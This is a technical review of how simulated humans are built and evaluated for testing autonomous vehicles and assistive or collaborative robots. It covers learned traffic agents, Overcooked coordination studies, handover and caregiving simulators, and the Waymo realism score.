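$$P(S_{1:\tau}\mid S_0,C)=\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta\!\left(k_t^i\mid S_{<t},C\right),$$

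where k is the token of vehicle i at step t. Eight seconds of traffic take 16 steps. Training raises the probability of the tokens that match what the recorded drivers did. Because the output is a list of probabilities, the network can give 60% to going straight and 40% to turning off. A model that predicted one average path would steer the car between the two roads.

Each vehicle's movement in a half-second step is independent of the movements the others make in that step. Two cars can therefore both set off into a junction in the same step, and neither can react to the other until the next one. The autonomous vehicle's software controls one car and the network controls the rest, which react to the autonomous vehicle with the same delay.

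SMART is fast, averaging under 10 milliseconds per step with a network of 7 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. It also transfers to some extent to new datasets. Wu and colleagues trained a version only on nuPlan's recordings and got reasonable traffic on the roads of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. This dataset, from the self-driving company Waymo, is the standard training data in the field, with about 487,000 training scenes of nine seconds each, or about 51 days of traffic.

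### Why small errors compound

In training, the network predicts each movement from a recorded past, but in a closed-loop test it has to predict from its own earlier output. If a token leaves a car slightly too close to the kerb, the next prediction starts from a position that recorded drivers rarely occupied, so it is less reliable and may move the car even closer.

If the network has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers, the expected number of bad steps over 16 steps is 1.29. That is about eight times the 0.16 expected if each mistake affected only one step. The autonomous vehicle can also trigger such mistakes by driving in a way no recorded driver did, which puts the traffic agents around it in unfamiliar situations. A bad policy is more likely to do this than a good one.

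Wu and colleagues prepare the network for its own mistakes by adding noise during training. They sometimes replace the correct token with a near neighbour and have the network predict the recorded driver's next position from the displaced position. The network learns to recover from random displacements, but its own mistakes are not random.

CAT-K, short for "closest among top K", trains a driving network on the network's own mistakes. The network drives through a recorded scene by itself. At every step, the simulator takes the network's K most probable movements and executes the one that ends closest to the recorded path. The network then learns which movement would bring the car back towards the recording. Staying close matters because if the simulated car has turned left where the real one went straight on, the recording offers no useful next movement. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation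 via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) uses CAT-K as its starting point.

Both methods still use a loss that depends only on the probability of the correct token. All wrong tokens count alike, whether they leave the car 20 cm off its path or inside a parked van. Pei and colleagues therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning, in the manner of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason. The network plays out a whole scene and gets a single reward r, the Waymo realism score, which includes collisions and driving off the road. The update uses the difference

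$$\mathcal{A}=r-\alpha,\qquad \alpha=0.77,$$

where α is roughly the score the model already achieves on average. Movements from rollouts that beat it become more probable and the others less so, while a penalty holds the network close to its earlier self. A final round of CAT-K training then restores some of the resemblance to human driving that the reinforcement stage wears away.

The full method improved the realism score only in the third decimal place, though that was enough for first place on Waymo's leaderboard at the time. It is sensitive to the threshold, with 0.76 and 0.78 both giving worse results than 0.77. Three standard reinforcement learning methods made the model worse. One difficulty is that a single score covers up to 128 road users over eight seconds and doesn't show which of them caused a problem. Because the benchmark's own score is also the reward, a higher score is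 weaker evidence that the traffic has become more realistic.

Some mistakes in simulated driving come from the recordings used for training. A driver may brake for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors couldn't detect, and a network trained on that recording will learn to stop for no apparent reason. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, correct such behaviour without retraining the simulator. They use it to generate several futures from each recorded start, apply rules to mark collisions, traffic violations and impossible movements, and train a second network to rate how reasonable a movement is, from 0 to 1. During a test, the simulator multiplies the probability of each candidate movement by e^(βR), where R is this rating and β sets the strength of the correction, and then rescales the probabilities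 to sum to 1. For example, if β = 2 and there are two candidates, one with probability 0.6 and a rating of 0.2 falls to 27%, while the other, with probability 0.4 and a rating of 0.9, rises to 73%.

This reduced collisions by 31% and traffic violations by 33%. On the standard Waymo protocol, Wang and colleagues measured a collision rate of 5.5% for SMART and 4.7% after CAT-K training, in rollouts of a few seconds. Real drivers almost never collide in so short a time. But they do sometimes run red lights and brake too late, so a filter that removes every violation makes the simulated drivers around the autonomous vehicle unrealistically well behaved.

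### Self-play

Traffic agents can also learn to drive without any recordings. In self-play, copies of one network control all the vehicles in a scene, and reinforcement learning improves the network. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use a very simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. At first the cars move at random. As the network improves, so does the traffic around each car, and the agents practise among vehicles that react to them.

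Such a reward does not favour human driving habits. Agents may reach their goals in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, and these habits can work well because every other driver is a copy of the same policy. One remedy is to add terms to the reward. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, GIGAFLOW, a large self-play system from 2025, needed nine, each tuned separately.

Once the reward has several terms, their weights can describe different kinds of driver. Training a new network for every set of weights would be slow, and Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, object that self-play typically needs retraining when the reward changes. Reward conditioning avoids much of this. The designer writes the reward as a weighted sum,

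$$R_{\mathbf{w}}=\sum_k w_k\,r_k,$$

draws a random weight vector **w** for each simulated driver in training, and gives the network that vector as an extra input. One network then learns the whole range, and the tester chooses a driver by setting **w**.

A driver is waiting to turn across traffic. The next completely safe gap comes in five seconds, and each second of waiting adds a penalty of 0.01, so the penalty for waiting is 0.05. With a collision weight of 12, the penalty for turning now is 0.12 at a 1% risk of collision and 0.06 at a 0.5% risk, so this cautious driver waits in both cases. With a weight of 6, the penalties are 0.06 and 0.03, and the driver turns only at the 0.5% risk. With a weight of 3, the driver turns at either risk.

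A tester can vary the reward weights within the range used in training, but adding a new term to the reward still requires retraining. The simulated aggressive driver in this example accepts more risk but estimates it perfectly. A real aggressive driver may also misjudge the gap, which poses a different danger to the oncoming car.

### What half an hour of human driving changes

Cornelisse and colleagues leave the simple reward as it is and add a small amount of human data. They first train a network to imitate recorded drivers, using as little as 30 minutes of driving, which is about 200 scenes. On its own this network, the anchor, is a poor driver. They freeze it and train a second network by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the anchor:

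$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\right)\right].$$

Here τ is the anchor, π is the policy in training, and D_KL measures how far apart their action probabilities are. With the divergence taken in this direction, the penalty is largest when the policy almost rules out something the anchor often does, such as slowing down for another car. The average is over situations the policy itself gets into, so the human recordings also influence its behavior in situations they never covered. Self-play supplies the rest of the experience, 20 billion steps or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

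To test the result, they put each policy in control of one car among replayed human traffic, in 10,000 scenes held back from training.

| Result among replayed traffic | Self-play alone | With a little human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Share of these with an impact above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Average duration of a run | 3.8 s | 6.4 s |
| Distance from the human's position, along the road | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |
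| Distance from the human's position, sideways | 2.4 m | 1.3 m |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The human data changed the cars' pace most. A policy trained for reward usually finishes as early as it can, because later rewards count for less, whereas people are content to arrive in reasonable time. With the human data, the cars slowed down, kept longer distances, stopped cutting in and gave way at junctions. Collisions fell, but the cars left the road more often. With only ten minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell to 1.4%, but total collisions rose. Increasing the data from 30 minutes to 30 hours made little further difference to at-fault collisions.

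SMART, with closed-loop fine-tuning and all 52 days of Waymo data, had an at-fault rate of 1.6% in the same test, but it beat the self-play policies on Waymo's realism score. When copies of SMART drove every vehicle, more than half left the road, and this share was almost the same with 10 minutes of training data as with 52 days. Wang and colleagues found that 12.5% left the road with a model of the same kind. Differences in how the two groups set up the test and counted departures probably explain the gap as much as differences in driving do, so comparisons of off-road rates across studies are of little use.

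Cornelisse and colleagues tested their "human-compatible" policies with recorded human drivers and cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, not with people driving in real time. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, partly because some replayed cars swerved into the policy's lane and left it almost no way to avoid a collision.

### Traffic agents that take requests

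Testers often want to simulate a particular kind of driver, such as one who brakes late or refuses to let the autonomous vehicle merge, but SMART's agents have no setting for this.

Lu and colleagues give each simulated driver four adjustable numbers, for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. To learn what the numbers mean, they score every recorded driver on the four measures, subtract what is usual for that kind of scene, and rescale the result to a standard deviation of one. The subtraction prevents a driver on an empty motorway from counting as careful merely because nothing was nearby. Each training label is the score plus random noise of the same size. A generative network then learns to produce trajectories that fit the labels, and sometimes has to work with one or more of them missing. During a test, the simulator can exaggerate a request by extrapolating from the network's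 output without the label (v_∅) through its output with the label (v_λ):

$$\tilde v=(1+w)\,v_\lambda-w\,v_\varnothing.$$

With w = 1.5, the response to a request for safer driving rose from 0.29 to 0.66 on the method's own scale. The responses to requests about speed and acceleration were much stronger, because every moment of driving gives information about these two quantities, while near-collisions are rare.

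A strong response to a setting can be misleading. The speed setting penalises speed, so a high value is meant to make cars drive more slowly. An early version responded about six times as strongly as the final one, but it did so by stopping 76% of the affected cars. In the final version, the cars drove at 95% of the recorded drivers' speed. The road setting is less convincing, because it improved the score on which Lu and colleagues had trained it while a direct measure of leaving the road got slightly worse. Even with no behaviour requested, 32.5% of the agents were off the road after eight seconds, compared with about 17% in the recordings. The model's realism score is also well below that of the best models without such controls.

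*ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this loss by leaving an existing model such as SMART unchanged and adding small networks that adjust its internal signals. An added network replaces a layer's output **h** with γ(z)·**h** + β(z), where z encodes the request. Training starts from γ = 1 and β = 0, so at first the traffic drives exactly as it does in the original model. The request can be a sketched path, a sentence, or a driving-style code extracted from another vehicle's recorded movements. About 5,000 scenes with matching requests, or 1% of the Waymo data, are enough for training.

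In the standard test, giving SMART a sketch cut its average position error from 1.50 m to 0.26 m. But the sketch was based on the path the real driver went on to take, so it revealed most of what SMART had to predict. Giving SMART a sentence reduced the error by only 10%.

In the more useful trial, Chen and colleagues assigned 250 simulated vehicles manoeuvres, such as a turn or a lane change, that the vehicles had not made in reality. They took the manoeuvres from other vehicles in similar surroundings. The simulated vehicles carried them out about 70% of the time. The collision rate rose from 5.6% to 8.4% with sketches and to 7.7% with style codes, although Chen and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. It fell slightly with sentences, which the model followed more loosely. For rare manoeuvres such as aggressive U-turns, the collision rate was 16% in well-matched surroundings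 and 32% in random ones. The model may carry out a request even when it doesn't suit the traffic. If a crash results, a tester has to decide whether it was caused by a fault in the autonomous vehicle or by an instruction that no driver would have followed.

### Choosing a traffic agent

| Traffic agent | Human likeness | Reaction to the autonomous vehicle | Control | Speed | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
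| Intelligent Driver Model | Good for traffic flow, poor for single encounters | Only to the car ahead in its lane | A few physical parameters | About 100,000 cars in real time on a workstation in 2000 | Each braking action follows from a formula |
| Imitation learning (SMART) | Highest | In half-second steps, unreliable in unfamiliar situations | Almost none | Under 10 ms per step | Low |
| Self-play | Poor without human data | Practised against reactive partners | Reward weights, if the network receives them | Simulators run 300,000 or more steps per second | The reward is readable, the network is not |
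| Controllable models | Varies, and falls when requests don't fit | As in the underlying model | Settings, sketches or sentences | Somewhat slower than the underlying model | The request is readable, the network is not |

The families also distort a test in different directions. A policy that cuts in too sharply will look safe among Intelligent Driver Model cars, which brake hard enough to avoid a collision, and may look safe among skilled self-play drivers too. Among imitation-learned drivers, a careful policy can have collisions that it did nothing to cause. So a developer might use the Intelligent Driver Model for routine rollouts, where an engineer can trace any odd result to its cause, and imitation-learned traffic for merges and junctions. Controllable agents suit specific questions, such as what happens if the driver behind doesn't give way. If a policy does well in one kind of traffic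 and badly in another, the developer has to check individual rollouts to find out which drivers were at fault.

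## How partners and human bodies are simulated in shared tasks

Pedestrians and drivers are mostly trying to get somewhere, so a simulator can model them with a path and some rules for avoiding other people. Someone who cooks with a robot, or needs its help to dress, also has a goal for the task, a sense of whose turn it is, and habits that the robot has to adapt to. If the robot touches the person, the simulator must model the person's body too. Few simulators model both behavior and bodies well. Simulators whose partners behave in the most interesting ways hardly model bodies, and in those with detailed bodies the person often sits still.

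### Two cooks in a kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, adapted the video game Overcooked into a now-popular test of how well a policy works with a partner. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and serve it, which earns the pair 20 points. At each step a cook can move one square, stand still or use whatever is in front of them. The test has five kitchens, which are difficult in different ways. One is so cramped that the cooks keep getting in each other's way, and in another neither cook can make a soup alone.

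Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play, which had worked well for Go, would produce policies that cooperate poorly. In a competitive game, a policy benefits from its opponent's mistakes. In their example, a policy designed for the worst case scores 7 points instead of the expected 3 when its opponent blunders. In a shared task, a policy designed for a perfect partner scores 1 point instead of the expected 8, because the partner doesn't do the other half of the task.

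The simulated humans were two small networks trained to imitate people. Each learned from a separate set of recorded games between pairs of people recruited online, with about 16 games per kitchen across the two sets. One network served as a practice partner during training. The other, called the proxy, was used only in the test, so policies could not learn its quirks in advance. Both networks sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into the other cook, so the simulator made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

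One policy learned by self-play, a second in a group of three that practised with one another, and a third by practising with the imitated human. In most kitchens the third also began with self-play, because policies that had a competent partner from the start tended to let the partner earn all the points. The first two scored very well with partners trained the same way, but with the proxy they struggled to match a policy that only imitated people. The third did much better with the proxy, though not as well as a policy trained with the proxy itself.

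The policy trained through self-play behaved rigidly. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only the top one and waited beside it while its partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it moved in only one direction and kept bumping into anyone coming the other way until they gave way.

Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play with one of the three policies. The policy trained with an imitated human scored highest in three kitchens and roughly the same as its best rival in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the self-play policy's habits and worked around them. The proxy can't learn during a game, so it made the rigid policies look worse than they were.

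The human proxy also plays more sensibly than some real people. Carroll and colleagues excluded from its training data any pair who scored less than about what one person could manage alone. They also removed 41 games from the user study because people did nothing, stopped early or mainly got in the policy's way, apparently to see how it would react. When the analysis included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). These exclusions are reasonable for a study of cooperation, but a robot in a hospital or a shop will meet people who get in its way on purpose, and the proxy was not trained on such people.

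### Why one partner is not enough

A policy that trains with a single partner encounters only the situations the two create. If both always go clockwise around a ring-shaped layout, neither learns what to do when someone comes the other way. To address this, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy with a population of partners, without using recordings of people.

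They began with 32 self-play policies that differed only in their random initial weights. These differences can lead to different conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise. If each policy is equally likely to settle on either direction, the chance that all 32 settle on the same one is about one in two billion. But all 32 were trained to expert level on the same task with the same reward, so none of them simulates a partner who moves slowly, forgets the dish or stops at the pot, unsure what to do.

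To get weaker partners, Strouse and colleagues also kept two earlier versions of each policy, one from before any training and one from when it reached half its final score. This made 96 partners without extra training. They froze all 96 so that the new policy had to adapt to them. In a separate experiment, they varied the design of the partners' networks. The table gives the average number of soups the new policy and a test partner delivered in 540 steps.

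| Test partner | Trained with experts only | Experts with varied network designs | Experts and earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated human | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Unfamiliar self-play policies | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Untrained policies | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 |

Random initialisation alone gave the worst result in every row. The policy in the last column had an advantage in the bottom row because it had trained with similar untrained partners. The top row is a fairer comparison, since none of the three policies had trained with an imitated human. Training with untrained partners may have helped because it gives a policy plenty of practice in walking around somebody who is standing still. Real people stand still for much of the game, but expert partners seldom do.

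The result also held in a study with 114 real people, who each played 20 one-minute games. The policy trained with earlier versions scored higher than one trained with an imitated human, and participants preferred it. They also preferred the policy trained with an imitated human to one trained in a group, a difference that soup counts alone would not have shown, because the two delivered about the same number.

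A half-trained policy is still an odd stand-in for a human beginner, because it pursues the same goal badly, while a person may have a different goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, a 2023 paper, describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so every partner in the population learns to make it. When a person who dislikes onions starts on tomato soup, the policy ruins the plan. Training more partners with different random seeds would not help, because the game's reward gives none of them a reason to cook tomatoes.

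Other methods encourage variety directly. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes CoMeDi, which rewards a new partner for doing badly with the existing ones, pushing it towards a different way of working. The new partner could learn to sabotage unfamiliar partners, so CoMeDi includes training to prevent this. The paper's own method trains a generative model on simulated partners or human games, then uses it to generate training partners.

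Human data remain scarce. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still builds its simulated humans from the games that Carroll and colleagues released in 2019. In the kitchen where neither cook can work alone, the simulated human used for testing is a network trained on three games, so a good score with this partner is weak evidence that a policy can work with people in general.

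### Instructor, collaborator and intruder

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests robot arms with simulated people who gesture, take objects and interfere. An Instructor shows the robot what to do, for example by pointing. A Collaborator works on the same object as the robot, as in a handover. An Intruder disrupts the task.

Each scenario follows a step-by-step script that specifies the person's role, the goal, the conditions on timing and order, the range of human movements, and what counts as success. A language model writes the script. Another model generates the body movements, and the software adjusts them so that, for instance, a pointing hand points at the right place. Liu and colleagues generated 2,000 interactions and kept 786. They discarded those in which, for example, a hand passed through an object or the robot could not reach its target.

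The benchmark has 13 tasks and more than 650 episodes. Each task has 50 episodes for adapting a policy and 10 for testing it, which makes 130 test episodes in total. Liu and colleagues tested three policies after adaptation. GR00T N1.5 and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. ACT is an imitation-learning policy without that pretraining.

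| Role and measure | GR00T N1.5 | π0.5 | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor: success | 53% | 53% | 43% |
| Instructor: synchronisation | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Instructor: correct order | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Collaborator: success | 50% | 46% | 37% |
| Collaborator: synchronisation | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Collaborator: correct order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intruder: success | 10% | 10% | 10% |
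| Intruder: synchronisation | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Intruder: correct order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The success rates are consistent with 30 Instructor episodes, 70 Collaborator episodes and 30 Intruder episodes. If so, the ten-point gap between ACT and the other policies on Instructor tasks is three episodes, too few to rank the policies with any confidence. The sharp drop in success on Intruder tasks is much clearer. All three policies tended to continue with their original plan after the person interfered.

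Synchronisation measures how well the robot's timing fits the person's. It captures delays that the success rate doesn't, since a robot can complete a handover after leaving the person holding a cup in mid-air for far too long. GR00T and π0.5 succeeded equally often on the Instructor tasks, but GR00T's timing was slightly better. The score for correct order, which measures compliance with the script's protocol, didn't distinguish the policies, but a perfect score on the Intruder tasks rules out wrong order as the cause of the failures there. Response time needs to be interpreted with more caution, because GR00T had the best possible value on the Intruder tasks, 0.000, and still failed nine times out of ten.

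Liu and colleagues fix each of the Intruder's disturbances in advance so that every policy faces the same one, which means the Intruder does not react to the robot. But a hand scripted to reach in after eight seconds might catch a slow robot in mid-movement and a fast one after it has finished. A real person who saw the arm still coming would probably pull their hand back or push the arm away.

In HRIBench's best-known result, Liu and colleagues trained GR00T on 20 demonstrations for each of three tasks on a small real arm, and it succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. When they first trained it on simulated interactions made for that arm and then on the same demonstrations, it succeeded in 13 of 30. This is evidence that the simulated data are useful for training. Validating the benchmark as a test would require showing that policies with higher simulated scores also do better with real people, and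 this experiment compared only two versions of one policy.

### When a language model writes the person's part

In HRIBench, as in the GROVE system for pedestrians, the language model finishes scripting the simulated person before the robot starts to move. This makes the person's behavior perfectly consistent and lets an engineer read the script before the test. But if the robot picks up the wrong cup, the person can object only if the script allows for that mistake.

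A language model can also play the partner during the rollout. The simulator gives the model a text description of the scene, the person's goal and the conversation so far, and the model generates the person's next remark or action. If the goal is a cup of tea and the robot has brought a bowl, the model might produce "No, the blue cup, next to the kettle". Because the model outputs text, a separate controller has to turn actions such as pointing into movement.

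Such a partner would probably be too easy to work with. Developers train language models to be helpful and clear, so the correction names the object, its colour and its location. A tired person might say "not that one", wave vaguely towards the kettle, and get the cup themselves after the second mistake. The model may also be too even-tempered, as patient in the twentieth rollout as in the first. But it may forget what it asked for, which would make it less consistent than a person.

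A tester could check these hypotheses by giving the same robot failures to people and to the model, and comparing how often their corrections name the object, how many mistakes they tolerate, and how often they take over the task. HRIBench's scores and its trials on a real arm measure the robot's performance, not how closely the partner resembles a person. Until someone makes the comparison for the task in question, a high score with a conversational partner should count only as a high score with a patient and articulate person.

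### The simulated patient

A robot that feeds or washes people needs a simulated human with a body. Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, provide one for six tasks: scratching an itch, bathing, giving a drink, feeding, dressing, and lifting an arm back onto a bed. The person has 40 movable joints and the proportions of an average man or woman. To represent disability, the simulator changes how the joints work:

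$$q_t=\bar q+\epsilon(-1)^{t},\qquad \tau'_{\max}=\beta\,\tau_{\max},\qquad (l'_{\min},\,l'_{\max})=\gamma\,(l_{\min},\,l_{\max}).$$

The first formula simulates tremor by shifting a joint's target angle by ε, up to 20 degrees, alternately above and below its intended value at each time step. With ε at 10 degrees in the shoulder, the target for a hand 60 cm away jumps by about 21 cm, although the arm's inertia and limited strength smooth the actual movement. The second formula simulates weakness by reducing a joint's maximum torque to between 25% and 100% of normal. The third reduces the joint's range of motion to between 50% and 100% of normal.

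The simulator gives each person one of the three limitations, so no simulated person is both weak and shaky. The tremor is also perfectly regular, whereas a real one comes and goes and may depend on whether the person is resting or reaching. A policy could learn to time its movements to the simulated tremor.

Assistive Gym uses a neural network trained on motion-capture data to check whether a simulated person's whole arm is in a possible pose. Fixed limits on each joint would still allow impossible poses, because how far an elbow or shoulder can turn depends on the rest of the arm. If the pose is impossible, the simulator puts the arm back where it was one step earlier. This stops the robot from twisting the arm too far, but the simulation doesn't model the injury that the same twist might cause.

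Discomfort enters through the score. The robot's total reward is its reward for the task plus

$$r_H=-\sum_i \alpha_i\,\omega_i\,C_i,$$

where each C is a cost, such as moving fast, pressing with more than 10 newtons near the target (about the weight of a litre of water) or spilling food. The weight ω sets how much each cost matters, and α switches it on or off for the task. The weights are 1 for spilling, 0.25 for speed and 0.05 for high force. Erickson and colleagues call these the person's preferences, but the default weights are the same for everyone. Somebody with a bruised arm has the same preferences as somebody without one. The 10-newton threshold is also a modelling choice, separate from the contact-force limits in safety standards.

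In the basic version the patient is passive. In the other version, Erickson and colleagues train the patient and the robot together on the same reward, and the patient learns to lean towards the spoon or push an arm into the sleeve. This raised task success by 30.4% on average. Some of that is realistic, since people do help when they can. But it is the Overcooked problem again, as robot and patient have only ever practised with each other and may have settled on a routine that no real patient knows. A patient trained this way can learn to avoid forces that lower the shared score, but never has a reason to refuse the spoon. (A later extension, Assistive VR Gym, lets a real person take over the patient's body in virtual reality.)

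### Hands that give and hands that wait

*HandoverSim* (Chao, Paxton and colleagues, 2022) simulates only the hand of a person giving an object to a robot, and takes its movements from recordings. Ten people picked up 20 household objects and held them out to an imaginary partner, which gave 1,000 scenes of just under three seconds each. The simulator replays the motion of the hand and the object together, but the fingers don't hold the object because noise in the recordings would make the contact forces unstable. When the recording ends, the hand stops in mid-air and waits.

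The simulated person lets go once both fingers of the gripper have touched the object for 0.1 seconds. If another part of the robot touches the object for that long while neither finger does, the person drops it. The robot fails if it touches the hand, drops the object or takes more than 13 seconds.

Under these rules, a motion planner that ignored the hand succeeded in 62.5% of scenes and touched the hand in 27.8%. A system designed for handovers succeeded about as often (64.6%) but touched the hand in 17.4%. A separate count of contacts is therefore essential, even though each contact is already scored as a failure.

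Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the hand doesn't adapt to the robot. They compare it to someone who is busy with another task and passes objects without looking. This does happen, but most people would look, at least the first few times. They would turn the object to suit the gripper, hold on until the robot seemed to have it, and snatch their fingers away if it came too close. The handover system had succeeded 82% of the time in an earlier trial with real people, which Chao and colleagues attribute partly to people helping.

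*Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) trains policies in the same environment. A policy trained there can learn to rely on every hand stopping and waiting, much as a mobile robot can learn to rely on simulated pedestrians making room.

*R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) simulates handovers from robot to human using a hand that doesn't move. The robot has to bring one of 16 objects near the palm without touching the hand. If the object has a handle or another part meant for the receiver, the robot must also leave that part free. The hand never closes on the object, so the simulation stops just before the person would take it.

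In trials with 30 people, Zhang and colleagues found that three of four handover methods did better than in simulation, which they attribute partly to people turning their wrists to meet the object. In simulation, the fourth method touched the hand least often, in 3.6% of trials, but participants gave it the lowest safety rating, 2.4 out of 5, because its gripper often covered the part they wanted to hold. Participants were judging safety more broadly than the simulator, which defines it by contact with the hand.

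### Skin, springs and muscles

Bathing requires contact, so it matters how hard the robot presses. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Simulation for Policy Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built a simulated human with a rigid skeleton and a soft exterior that deforms under pressure. A language model describes a person, such as a tall, heavy man sitting in a chair, and turns the description into numbers for body shape and joint angles. This gives much more variety than using only one average man and one average woman.

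Simulating the soft exterior takes a lot of computing, so Wang and colleagues switched it off when they collected training data. Their policies for scratching and for bathing a forearm each learned from 4,000 simulated demonstrations on rigid human bodies that kept still. The policies used a depth camera and had no sense of touch.

Both succeeded about 96% to 97% of the time in simulation. The simulated bathing test counts a point on the arm as washed if the end of the robot's arm comes within 10 mm of it, so a towel held just above the skin can get a full score. In a trial with five people, the robot wiped 84 of 100 adhesive strips off the forearm. Wang and colleagues traced the misses to places where the towel didn't press hard enough. The simulated score could not have predicted these misses because it did not require pressure.

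In half of the trials, participants moved their arm along the armrest once before the robot touched them. Bathing went as well as it did with a still arm, but scratching succeeded in eight of ten trials instead of all ten. This is encouraging, but the participants moved at the experimenters' request. An arm that jerks away from a cold towel moves faster and at a worse time, when the robot is already touching it.

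A cheaper way to simulate contact is to put springs and dampers between the robot and the body. *Beyond Heuristics* (2026) does this for a robot that walks behind a person and holds them at the pelvis to prevent falls. Within set limits, the force is

$$\mathbf F=\mathbf K\,\mathbf q+\mathbf D\,\dot{\mathbf q},$$

where **q** is the displacement between the person and the robot's grip, **K** the stiffness and **D** the damping. The result depends heavily on how the developer tunes these constants. If the robot pulls the grip 2 cm out of place and holds it there, a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre gives a force of 10 newtons, and 2,000 newtons per metre gives 40. The same movement could pass a force limit with one setting and fail with the other. The simulated person here does at least walk, with a gait learned by reinforcement learning.

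Muscles matter when the question is what a robot's push does inside the body. *Embodied Human Simulation for Quantitative Design and Analysis of Interactive Robotics* (2026) uses a full-body model with 90 rigid segments, 206 joints and 700 muscles with their tendons, and attaches it to devices such as an exoskeleton. Each muscle follows a Hill-type model, which in its usual form is

$$f=f_{\max}\left[a\,f_L(l)\,f_V(v)+f_P(l)\right].$$

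Here a is the muscle's activation, from 0 to 1. The function f_L gives the force the muscle can produce at length l, and f_V reduces that force when the muscle shortens quickly. The last term, f_P, is the passive pull of a stretched muscle. Activation also lags behind the nerve signal. With a fixed time constant of 50 milliseconds, for example, a muscle that receives a full signal reaches 63% activation after 50 milliseconds and 86% after 100.

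These models can estimate muscle forces and joint loads, which the 2025 review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* counts among their main advantages. A tester could use them to check whether an exoskeleton that helps the knee puts more load on the hip. The review recommends simpler models of rigid segments when speed matters, as in a robot's planner or safety filter.

But the muscle equations need a nerve signal from another source, which might be a controller that makes the body walk or reach efficiently. The body won't flinch unless the developer adds a reflex, and high load on a joint won't affect its behavior as pain would unless some rule converts load into pain and pain into movement. So even the most detailed of these bodies can be as unresponsive as the passive patient in Assistive Gym.

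A tester could add a simple flinch to any of these simulated humans. After an unexpected touch, the person's arm would pull back with a random delay, speed and distance. The code would be short, but the right values depend on whether the person saw the robot coming, whether their skin was already sore, and whether the last attempt went badly. To measure these values, researchers would have to startle or hurt people, including the frail patients for whom accuracy matters most.

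## How the realism of simulated humans is measured

Testers need recordings of real people to check whether simulated humans behave like them. Driving has by far the most recordings and the best-developed measure of realism, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest for traffic agents that began in 2023. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines traffic agents as realistic if they match the full distribution of human behaviour. That distribution includes distracted drivers, so the safest simulated traffic is not necessarily the most realistic.

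Realism is difficult to measure from recordings because each recorded scene has only one outcome. A driver who turned left at a junction might have turned right on another day.

### Distance from the recorded path

The simplest comparison is displacement error, the distance between where a simulated road user is and where the real one was at the same moment, averaged over the run. Suppose the recorded driver took the left branch of a fork and ended up 10 m left of the middle. One model picks a branch at random, so its final position is exactly right half the time and 20 m out the other half. Another always drives straight into the barrier between the branches and ends up 10 m out. Both have an average final error of 10 m, although only the first drives like a person.

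Testers can instead run the model many times and keep the smallest error. This separates the two models at the fork, but it ignores the other runs, so a model can score well with one sensible run and 31 absurd ones. In the 2023 contest, the winning entry had a larger average error than one rival (3.86 m against 2.13 m), although it clearly beat that rival on the contest's own score. Their smallest errors were almost the same (1.67 m and 1.68 m).

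### How the Waymo score works

An entrant's model receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It then simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second. Each rollout must simulate all road users in the scene together, including the autonomous vehicle. The test set has 44,920 scenes.

The scoring software reduces each rollout to a few features. In the 2023 version there were nine:

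- four for motion: speed, acceleration, turning rate and the change in turning rate
- three for interaction: distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision occurs
- two for the map: distance to the road edge, and whether the road user leaves the road.

The current rules, on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, add running a red light and restrict time to collision to vehicles.

For each feature, the software builds a histogram of the simulated values and looks up how probable the recorded values are under it. In an invented example, the feature is the speed of a single car near a junction. Thirty-two rollouts of 80 steps give 2,560 simulated speeds, which the software sorts into four bins.

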